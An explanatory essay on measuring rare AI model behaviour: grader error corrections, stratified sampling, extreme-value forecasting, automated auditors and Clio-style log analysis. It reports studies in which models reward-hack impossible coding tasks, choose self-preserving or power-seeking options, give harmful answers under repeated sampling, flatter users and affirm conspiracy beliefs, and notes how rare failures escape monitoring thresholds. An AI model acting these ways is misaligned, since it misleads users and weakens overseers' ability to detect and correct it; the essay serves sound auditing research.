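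For rare behaviour, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in either can be larger than the answer. In the example with 10 true cases in a million, the auditor assumes a specificity of 99.9%, and the formula gives exactly 10 if that is correct. If the true specificity is 99.89%, the grader raises about 100 more false alarms and the formula gives 121 cases. If it is 99.91%, the formula gives −101.

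Even if the auditor knew both accuracy rates exactly, chance variation in the number of false alarms would give the estimate a typical error of about 35 cases per million. If the auditor estimated the specificity from 10,000 harmless conversations checked by hand, uncertainty about it would add a typical error of about 350 per million. Reducing that added error to 10 per million would require checking more than 12 million harmless conversations by hand, far more than the million in the audit.

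The problem also occurs with less extreme numbers. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant people had a positive rapid test for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, mainly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a similar failure with a language model as grader. For one film catalogue, the specificity estimate relied on only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

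An auditor can instead start from the human labels and use the grader only to make their average more precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines one such method, PPI++. PPI++ has no denominator that can approach zero, but a labelled sample of a few thousand conversations would almost certainly contain none of the ten cases. For very rare behaviour, the most reliable approach is to have people check everything the grader flags and report the number they confirm as a minimum.

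Comparisons are easier than counts because errors that are the same on both sides mostly cancel. Kaplan relies on this when comparing a model before and after a change. But errors that depend on the user don't cancel. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations in standard English and 0.2% of those in a dialect, dialect speakers will appear to get bad answers twice as often, even if the model never gives one. Edwards and colleagues advise estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each group when they may differ.

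The choice of grader is another source of error, and collecting more conversations doesn't reduce it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors in tests on safety and political ideology were 53–70% too small when they left out the variation from changing the grader or the wording of its instructions. As the sample grows, the confidence interval shrinks around an estimate that may still be wrong, so the interval becomes less likely to include the true value.

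Kaplan attributes only 2–16% of the variability in comparisons to the grader, which seems to contradict this result. But Kaplan had the same grader score the same answers twice, which doesn't measure how much different graders would disagree, so both results can be true. An auditor should try at least two graders before trusting a narrow interval.

### A million combinations of context

A large sample can also miss the contexts in which a fault occurs. Contexts differ in many ways, such as whether memory is on, the account is paid, the user writes in English, or the conversation is long. Twenty such yes-or-no features make 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Even if all the combinations were equally common, a random sample of a million conversations would miss more than a third of them.

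Few faults are likely to depend on all twenty features at once, so the task is usually easier than that number implies. If each feature is present in half of all conversations and the features are unrelated, any particular combination of five occurs in one conversation in 32. A hundred random conversations would probably include it. Rare features are the main difficulty. If three unrelated features each occur in 2% of conversations, all three occur together in one conversation in 125,000.

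An auditor can also miss a large change by leaving a single setting untested. One model in Kaplan's experiment could reason before answering. After extra training in which 75% of the medical advice was harmful, the model with reasoning on gave acceptable answers to the self-interest questions 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, a difference well within the noise. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. Businesses sometimes shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so users could encounter the worse behaviour.

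### Small groups and weighted samples

The simplest way to choose conversations is to take a *uniform sample*, in which each has the same chance of selection. It represents the traffic fairly, but includes few conversations from small groups. Suppose 1% of a million conversations are in a minority language, and the model fails in 5% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.545%. A uniform sample of 10,000 would include about 100 conversations in the minority language, with about five failures.

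An auditor could hardly detect the problem from the overall rate. If the minority group had the same 0.5% failure rate as everyone else, the overall rate would fall by only 0.045 percentage points, which is less than the sample's typical error of 0.07 points.

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and samples each separately. The table compares the uniform sample with a stratified sample of 5,000 conversations from each language group.

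| | Uniform sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the minority language | About 100 | 5,000 |
| Expected failures among them | 5 | 250 |
| Typical error of the minority group's rate | 2.2 points | 0.3 points |
| Typical error of the overall rate | 0.07 points | 0.10 points |

The stratified sample measures the minority group's rate about seven times as precisely and the overall rate slightly less precisely. For the overall rate, the auditor has to weight the results by each group's share of the traffic: 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 0.545%. Without the weights, the auditor would estimate a failure rate of 2.75%, about five times the true figure.

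Weighting also magnifies grading mistakes. Each sampled conversation from the majority group represents 198 conversations in the traffic, and each one from the minority group represents two. If the grader wrongly flags one majority conversation, the estimated number of failures rises by 198.

Stevenson notes that stratifying can make the overall estimate more precise than a simple random sample would, if answers vary little within strata compared with the differences between them. This works best when each stratum's share of the sample matches its share of the population. An auditor therefore has to decide whether the overall rate or the rate for small groups matters more.

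Weighting can also correct for people who decline to take part. In the HIV survey, 19 of the 244 pregnant participants refused the test, and they differed from the others in age, education and some risk behaviours. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested participants who resembled those who refused. This changed the corrected estimate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. An auditor could do the same with donated chat histories, but only for characteristics that the study records. If people with embarrassing conversations refuse to donate them, weighting by age and sex won't make up for the missing conversations.

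Stratified sampling is most valuable for rare behaviour that is concentrated in a known part of the traffic. Stevenson describes *risk-based sampling*, in which animal health officials test more heavily where disease is more likely. Suppose a dangerous behaviour occurs in one conversation in 100,000, but 90% of cases come from the 1% of conversations in which users mention a mental health crisis. Within that group, the rate is about one in 1,100. An auditor who samples only that group needs about 3,300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a case, compared with 300,000 when sampling from all traffic. If the auditor has guessed wrong and the behaviour occurs mainly in ordinary conversations, those 3,300 will probably contain no cases, and the auditor will have learned nothing about how often it occurs in the other 99% of the traffic.

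## Can rare behaviour be forecast or provoked instead of waited for?

An auditor who wants a good chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour in random conversations has to read about three million of them. To avoid this, the auditor can either measure how close the model comes to the behaviour in a much smaller test and extrapolate, or set up conversations that make the behaviour more likely. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the corresponding aims estimation (finding how probable a rare event is) and exploration (finding what such events look like).

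### Forecasting from near misses

ChatGPT had a quirk of mentioning goblins in unrelated conversations, and *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) uses it as a harmless test case. Suppose a developer asks a new model 1,000 ordinary questions and none of the answers mentions goblins. The developer expects users to ask 100,000 questions after release and wants to know how bad the worst answer will be.

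Many answers to the same question show how likely a goblin is to appear, whereas a single answer shows only whether one did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, defines a query's *elicitation probability*, p, as the share of answers to it that show the behaviour. A question about garden ornaments might have a p of one in 1,000 and a question about tax one in a billion, but a single answer to either would almost certainly contain no goblin.

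Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which can take any value. Any point on a straight line through the scores therefore converts back to a valid probability, whereas a line through the raw probabilities could rise above 1.

They then take the ten highest scores and work out what share of the queries scored at least as high as each one. With 1,000 queries, that share is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth. They fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share, S:

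log S = aψ + b

To forecast the highest score among n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose the ten points lie exactly on a line, with a p of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the tenth query and 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) for the highest. When the share becomes ten times smaller, the size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Because of the double logarithm, each further tenfold step along the line reduces it by a quarter again, to 2.25, 1.69 and then 1.27.

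| Share of queries at least this risky | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.65 | 1 in 178 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | −1.07 | 1 in 18 | Forecast |

Among 100,000 users' questions, the developer should expect about one that produces a goblin every 49 answers.

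The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. For many kinds of data, raising a high threshold by a fixed amount reduces the share of values above it by the same factor each time. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow this pattern. They support the assumption with an analogy to how models improve during training, rather than a proof, and then test it on data.

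They forecast three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, or 1 in 49 in the example. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 49, the same line gives a frequency of one query in 100,000. *Aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

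1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 questions had a p of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one goblin would be 63%. Prevalence, by contrast, is the average of p over all the queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on requests for dangerous information. They had a language model write up to 100,000 requests on each of 19 topics. When they used samples of 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

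Across all test sizes, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these large errors were for probabilities close to zero, where even a huge ratio is a small absolute difference. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they can falsely reassure a developer.

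These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which software can calculate without generating any answers. This takes little compute, but a model can convey the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and checked whether they contained a relevant keyword. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, the worst-query forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When the highest p exceeded one half in the larger set of queries but not in the smaller one, the forecast had predicted this 75% of the time.

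In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt instead of the user's request. They had a model write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then measured how likely each one made Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of that probability under the worst system prompt were off by an average of 0.05. The error was 0.14 when no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The bell-curve method's error was 0.18, so the advantage was modest. A model's choice between two options may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in open conversation.

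### When a forecast fails

All these forecasts assume that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. If the developer tests the model on accountants' questions and then releases it to people who write fantasy games, the forecast applies only to accountants' questions. Jones and colleagues didn't study such shifts. They hope that past traffic will usually represent future traffic, but acknowledge that people may find new uses for a model and that attackers may adapt to it.

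Even a random sample of the right traffic can be too small to include the queries that matter. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million and makes a model likely to answer a request it should refuse. A developer who tested a million prompts would very likely miss this kind, but about a hundred of them would turn up among ten billion prompts after release. A forecast line fitted to the test results would then describe only the other prompts.

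Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on toxic prompts from real users in WildChat. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. They had divided the prompts at random, so a difference between the test and deployment distributions can't explain the error. The deployment was also only about eight times larger than the test, much less than the hundredfold increase that Jones and colleagues attempted.

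The two papers may disagree because of their data. Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that chance alone usually makes the forecast too high. If the points curve away from the line, the error can go in either direction, and an unseen kind of risky query makes the forecast too low. Jones and colleagues generated all their requests on a topic by giving one instruction to one model, so the requests were probably more alike than real users' prompts. The WildChat result therefore seems a better warning about production traffic, although it covers only one behaviour in models of at most 32 billion parameters.

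A developer can partly check a forecast by fitting the line to 1,000 queries and seeing whether it predicts the results for another 10,000. This would show whether the line should curve, but it would not reveal a kind of query missing from both sets. Schwarzer and Niekum propose a remedy that only someone able to retrain the model can use, which is to train it until its worst cases become easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

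### Measuring small probabilities cheaply

The method also needs a value of p for each query, which can take many samples to estimate. If the model mentions goblins in one answer in 10,000, an auditor needs about 100,000 answers to that question to see ten mentions.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses *importance sampling* to reduce the number of answers needed. The researchers alter the model's internal activity so that it produces the behaviour more often, then sample answers from the altered version. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 250 of 500 altered answers mention goblins, and each of those is 5,000 times less probable under the original model. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a case, so the weighted total is 0.05 cases in 500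 answers, an estimated rate of one in 10,000.

This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of an altered version. It periodically shifts effort to unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare behaviour, but identifying them still requires access to the model's internal activity.

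Angell and colleagues also show that one answer reveals little about how a model might answer the same request again. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always picked the most probable token, but 74% produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. Ordinary rewording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so a careful measurement for one wording may be far off for another user's wording.

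They then used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecast was accurate. But this was an easy test, because they had 25 rewordings of each request and split them at random, so the 30% included other versions of almost every request in the 70%.

### Automated auditors

The alternative to forecasting a rare behaviour is to look for it directly. An *automated auditor* is a language model that converses with the tested model, called the target, and tries to bring out a specific behaviour. A grader then scores the conversation.

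BLOOM, an open-source auditing tool, starts from a short description of a behaviour, such as "mentions goblins when the user hasn't". An auditor model works out what would count as an example, invents varied scenarios in which the behaviour might occur, and then plays the user for several turns. A grader reads the transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appears, from 0 to 10. It gives a lower score if the simulated user told the target model to behave that way.

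Skapars and Manino designed BLOOM-WILT to find more cases of the behaviour while keeping the conversations realistic. It changes BLOOM in two ways. First, the auditor revises its approach based on which earlier conversations scored highest. Second, the tool steers the target's answers towards the behaviour by combining the target's usual next-token probabilities with those it gives when instructed to show the behaviour. The tool therefore needs the target's token probabilities, but not its weights, and can't audit a service that returns only text.

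The researchers tested four small open models on eight behaviours, with 100 scenarios for each combination of model and behaviour. With the same computing budget, BLOOM-WILT got a higher average score than BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations. In every combination, it also found several conversations with the maximum score. On three behaviours, BLOOM made Qwen3.5-4B look safer than Llama 3.2 3B by more than 30 percentage points, but the two were about equally unsafe under BLOOM-WILT.

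Steered answers might not reflect what a model would say on its own, so Skapars and Manino tested six combinations by giving the target the same messages without steering. Ordinary sampling eventually matched the score of the steered answers in all six, but only by taking the best of between 11 and 898 answers to each message. So steering mostly speeds up the discovery of behaviour that the target can produce anyway.

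The scores poorly predicted how many ordinary answers had to be sampled to match the effect of steering. For two behaviours in the same model, steering raised the score by similar amounts, but matching the increase took 63 ordinary answers for one and 898 for the other. Skapars and Manino say their scores measure how readily they can elicit a behaviour, not necessarily how often it occurs in practice.

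### What the auditor model is told

An auditor model's results also depend on the material it receives. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Audit tools of the trade* using Petri, a tool in which the auditor invents the whole scenario, including the user and the results of any software tools. One behaviour they studied was *reward hacking*, which here means using an unintended workaround on an impossible programming task. Some auditors received a real codebase for inspiration, and others received transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. Three graders scored each audit from 1 to 10, and the table gives the average of about 20 audits.

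| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5's score as a target ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, depending on which model audited it and what that model had read. An auditor who ran only one version of the audit could have reported that Grok almost never cheats or that it nearly always does.

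The transcripts came with the benchmark's abstract, which describes how its authors set up impossible tasks. When Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract, most of the rise in scores remained. The auditors therefore seem to have learned mainly how to create situations that provoke reward hacking, rather than anything about the target's habits. The rise disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking differently.

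The reason the codebase lowered scores is less clear. The codebase may have made the auditors less inventive, or the targets may have behaved better because the tasks seemed more realistic. In the two pairs with clear drops, the graders also rated the scenarios as more realistic with the codebase, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before the main study.

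### From a possible case to a rate

A provoked case shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how often users encounter it. The developer can still use the transcript to look for a cause or to train the behaviour away, and may delay a release if even one occurrence would be unacceptable. But as Jones and colleagues point out, a search can find cases too rare ever to come up in practice, and it can miss a behaviour if it doesn't cover the inputs that trigger it.

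To estimate prevalence, an auditor can weight each kind of conversation by its share of the traffic, as with a stratified sample:

prevalence = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here w is the share of all conversations that are of that kind, and p is the probability that the deployed system shows the behaviour in one of them. Suppose an automated auditor gets a model to mention goblins while helping someone name a pet, and the deployed product does this in 2% of such conversations. If one conversation in 50,000 is about naming a pet, pet-naming produces one case per 2.5 million conversations. If one in 500 is, it produces one case per 25,000, although the auditor's transcript would be the same.

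The auditor can estimate p by repeating the conversation many times in the real product, without steering. A realistic simulated user helps, because people's later messages depend on the replies they get. BLOOM-WILT's token probabilities could in principle supply the weights for importance sampling instead. But the tool normally excludes tokens to which the original model assigns very low probability, so the estimate would leave out any case that requires such a token.

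The traffic shares are harder to obtain, but when they are known, a rare failure rate can be estimated from far fewer answers than uniform sampling requires. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) demonstrates this with school mathematics problems whose details can be changed. Models fail disproportionately often on a small set of versions, so the method samples those versions more often and weights the results to correct for this. The paper finds that models with over 99.9% accuracy can still differ by a factor of up to 2.4 in how often they fail.

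Nobody has an exact description of what users will type. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an artificial distribution of prompts, built from another model's vocabulary. The method needs only the target model's text output, and it estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one prompt in ten gets a long answer, one in ten of those gets a very long answer, and one in ten of those gets an enormous one, the probability of an enormous answer is one in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution. They are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but the researchers warn that they don't show how common such answers are in deployment.

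For real users, the shares have to come from production traffic. Angell and colleagues say that modelling ordinary users' prompts would be an extremely valuable next step for their method. A developer can instead estimate frequencies by replaying past conversations, which a later section covers, but very rare behaviour is hard to measure that way too.

Even with good values of w and p, the sum is a minimum, because it includes only the kinds of conversation that the auditor thought to search. The auditor learns even less from a failed search. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that searches for inputs that trigger the rarest outputs often find none, which makes the estimated probability zero when the true one isn't. The auditor can use a random sample of the unsearched traffic to put an upper limit on the behaviour's rate there. But if 3,000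 sampled conversations contain no goblins, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which is 25 times the larger of the two pet-naming estimates.

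## What can a developer learn from its own conversation logs?

The developer of a chat product already has the number missing from the goblin estimate, the share of real conversations about naming a pet. Its logs also contain the answers people received, which reflect any effects of memory, routing and the system prompt. But nobody can read millions of conversations, and many users have written things they wouldn't want an employee to see.

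*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., December 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to deal with both problems. Language models read the conversations, and analysts normally see only descriptions of large groups of them.

### How Clio works

Suppose the sample includes the consultant's conversation about her raise. Clio first extracts its *facets*, which are features such as length, language and topic. Ordinary software counts the turns, and a small Claude model identifies the language and summarises the request in a sentence or two. The model is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so the summary might be only "The user wanted advice on negotiating a salary."

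Clio then converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into a chosen number of groups by putting each one in the group whose centre is nearest. The consultant's conversation would probably join others about pay.

Next, Clio discards any group with too few conversations or separate accounts. For each remaining group, a larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and description that distinguish the group from its neighbours. Another model removes descriptions that still contain private information. Because a large sample can produce thousands of groups, Clio also arranges them under broader headings.

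An analyst can then compare the groups by any facet, such as the share of conversations in Spanish or the share in which Claude refused. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

How Anthropic samples conversations affects every rate it measures. In some runs it picks conversations at random, and in others it picks Claude's replies at random and keeps the conversations they came from. A conversation with 100 replies is much more likely to enter the second kind of sample than one with two replies, so a problem that develops over long conversations will look more common when Anthropic samples by reply.

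### How accurate it is

Anthropic's staff compared Clio's output with real conversations, half of them chosen at random and half flagged by safety filters. They also ran Clio on conversations that Claude had written on known topics in 15 languages.

| What Anthropic checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Accurate summaries, among 200 real conversations | 96% |
| Accurate group titles | 99% for random conversations, 96% for flagged ones |
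| Conversations in the wrong group | About 3% |
| Correct topic, among 19,476 ordinary synthetic conversations | 94% |
| Correct topic, among 19,488 synthetic conversations on harmful subjects | 84% |
| Agreement with people on how concerning a conversation was | Rank correlation of 0.84 |

Accuracy on the ordinary synthetic conversations was above 92% in every language, but Claude both wrote and sorted them, so real ones may be harder to sort. Accuracy was lower on harmful subjects, which Tamkin and colleagues attribute partly to Claude's evasiveness and partly to overlap between the categories. The most common error in the summaries of real conversations was that, when a long chat covered several subjects, the summary sometimes left some out, usually keeping the more harmful requests.

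Most of these checks concern the topics people asked about. A tool can identify the topic correctly and still grade the answer poorly, so any study of the assistant's conduct has to check its graders separately.

The ratings of how concerning a conversation was did help Anthropic find faults in the deployed system's safety filters. The filters often flagged harmless requests for help with a CV or with statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

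### The values in Claude's answers

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Clio's methods to study which values Claude expresses. They define a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that seems to influence an answer. For example, if someone complains that their job doesn't match their role, an answer that suggests reshaping the role expresses "personal agency", and one that suggests learning new skills expresses "professional growth".

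The researchers started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended mainly on interpretation rather than facts. Most were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also labelled the values. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate in 98.8% of the cases they checked.

Claude's answers expressed 3,307 different values. A few were common in many settings, such as helpfulness (23% of conversations) and transparency (17%), but most were rare and depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

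To find such links, Huang and colleagues compared the number of times a value and a task occurred together with the number expected if they were unrelated. They divided the difference by the amount it would typically vary by chance to get a *residual*, and treated a link as significant if this was above 4.33. Suppose a value and a task each appear in 1% of 300,000 conversations. They would occur together about 30 times if they were unrelated, so if they occur together 60 times, the residual is 5.5. With a tenth as many conversations and the same percentages, it would be only 1.7. Because the residual also depends on the number of conversations, a high one is good evidence that a link exists but a poor measure of its size.

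The values Claude expressed also varied with the user's. Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of these conversations and resisted them in 5%, mostly when people wanted harmful or explicit material. When the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20% of its supportive answers and 1% of its strongly resistant ones.

Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic. The task might also explain some of the mirroring. Users expressed "authenticity" most often when they wanted marketing copy, fiction or career materials, and an assistant might aim for authenticity in such writing even if the user never mentioned it.

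The labels depend on the grader's instructions too. The grader labelled users as expressing values in 64% of conversations, but in 45% when a stricter prompt told it to count only explicit statements. Huang and colleagues also warn that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own answers.

### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on their values. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each problem in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

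The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, Claude told people that everyday events proved a conspiracy against them, using words like "CONFIRMED". The rates for the other two problems were also between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe problem, compared with about 5% of those on health and wellness and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic.

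These figures describe potential harm, because a log seldom shows what somebody did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had actually adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% that users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written that they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to the same chat to report what happened.

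The ratings are also less precise than the percentages suggest. Opus was within one level of the human rating in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as agreement with "severe". For behaviour this rare, even a few false alarms can change the rate a lot. The initial filter also lost about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture and shouldn't be read as precise estimates.

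Some of the ratings measure the user's conduct as much as Claude's. For example, one criterion for a severe rating is that the user systematically hands over moral judgements to the AI. Two conversations could therefore receive different ratings even if Claude gave the same advice in both. The group descriptions are more informative about Claude's behaviour. When the problem was false beliefs, Claude had mostly agreed too readily with what the user already thought, and had rarely invented facts.

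A newer study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), measures Claude's conduct more directly. It found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of one million random conversations. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, a grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

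OpenAI publishes more about its users than about ChatGPT's conduct. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* describes a 2025 paper on who uses ChatGPT and why, based on the logs of 1.5 million users, and OpenAI now publishes regular data on adoption and use as OpenAI Signals. However, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog compares the rates of several kinds of undesirable model behaviour in production traffic with the rates on the public WildChat conversations. OpenAI appears to base the production rates on at least roughly 200,000 conversations per model, and it publishes only aggregate results.

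### When a gap between groups isn't unequal treatment

Sycophancy is more common in conversations about relationships, so people who often ask about relationships will see more of it, even if Claude treats everyone alike. Groups of users do ask about different things. For example, Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss elderly care.

Refusals show how this can mislead an auditor. Suppose a model refuses 1% of ordinary requests and 11% of medical ones, whoever is asking. Medical requests make up 10% of Group A's requests and 30% of Group B's. The overall refusal rates are then

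Group A: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%

Group B: 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11% = 4%

In the logs, the model refuses Group B twice as often as the other group, although it responds the same way to the same request from either group. The groups ask about different topics, and this makes it look as if the model treats them differently. Statisticians call this *confounding*.

*Standardisation* corrects for it by calculating what each group's rate would be if both had the same mix of topics:

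standardised rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here r is the group's own refusal rate on a topic, and w is that topic's share of the common mix. If the two groups are equally large, medical requests make up 20% of the total. With that mix, both groups would have the same refusal rate, 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%.

Standardisation can also reveal unequal treatment that is not visible in the overall rates. Suppose the model refuses 31% of Group A's medical requests and everything else stays the same. Group A's overall refusal rate rises to 4%, equal to Group B's, but the standardised rates are 7% for Group A and 3% for Group B.

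When the gap between two groups varies by topic, the standardised gap depends on the topic mix applied to both groups. If the model refuses 15% of one group's medical requests and 11% of the other's, and the groups' refusal rates are equal on other topics, the standardised gap is 0.4 percentage points when medical requests make up 10% of the mix and 1.2 points when they make up 30%. An auditor should therefore also report the rates for each topic.

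The original gap still matters because Group B's members encounter twice as many refusals. If many refusals of medical requests are unnecessary, they affect Group B more, and making the model less cautious on medical topics would help that group most. OpenAI's audit of users' names couldn't detect this kind of difference.

Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison over time. They applied their ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Problems became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The riskiest subjects also took up a growing share of the conversations, but this can't explain the whole rise, because problems became more common within those subjects too.

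The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to the new models. The mix of people who gave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their difficulties. Adjusting for conversation topic doesn't rule out either explanation.

### What standardisation can't correct

Two groups of users can ask for different things within the same broad topic. Suppose the model refuses 35% of medical requests about drug doses and 5% of other medical requests. If doses account for 20% of one group's medical requests and 40% of another's, the model refuses 11% of the first group's requests and 17% of the second's. Standardising by the topic "medical" does not remove this gap, even though the model treats both groups' requests alike.

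Narrower topics reduce this problem but leave fewer conversations in each. If a small group has 1,000 conversations spread evenly over 100 topics, each topic has ten. If the true refusal rate is 1%, about 90% of the topics would show no refusals. When a group has no conversations on a topic, the logs contain no rate for that group and topic to use in standardisation.

The way a tool groups conversations into topics can also hide real differences in how the model treats users. One of the example summaries in Clio's instructions notes that the AI system refused the request. If summaries mention refusals, the software may put refused and answered requests on the same subject into separate groups. An auditor who compares users only within those groups would then miss much of the unequal treatment. To avoid this, the developer can define topics from the user's request alone, preferably the opening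 message, because users write later messages in response to the model.

A developer may not know which group a user belongs to. A log shows the language of a conversation, but usually not the user's race or education. Guessing these from the text makes the problem worse, because the guess depends on the conversation's subject and the user's writing style.

Logs are better for finding suspicious differences than for explaining them. If refusal rates for medical requests still differ between groups after standardisation, the developer can use those requests in a paired-prompt audit to test whether a cue about the user causes the difference. If the gap disappears in the audit, it may have come from differences in wording or details that the topic labels missed, or from a cue that the audit didn't reproduce.

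### What privacy protections hide

Clio's minimum group sizes protect people whose conversations are unusual enough to identify them. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish the exact number of groups Clio creates, because it could help abusers keep their activity small enough to avoid notice. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from tools like Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum size.

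With that minimum, a pattern has to occur in at least one in 2,000 conversations to form its own group in a sample of 100,000, or one in 20,000 in a sample of a million. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would produce about ten cases in the larger sample, and Clio would discard them even if it put all of them in their own group. If it put them in a larger group, that group's description probably wouldn't mention them. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

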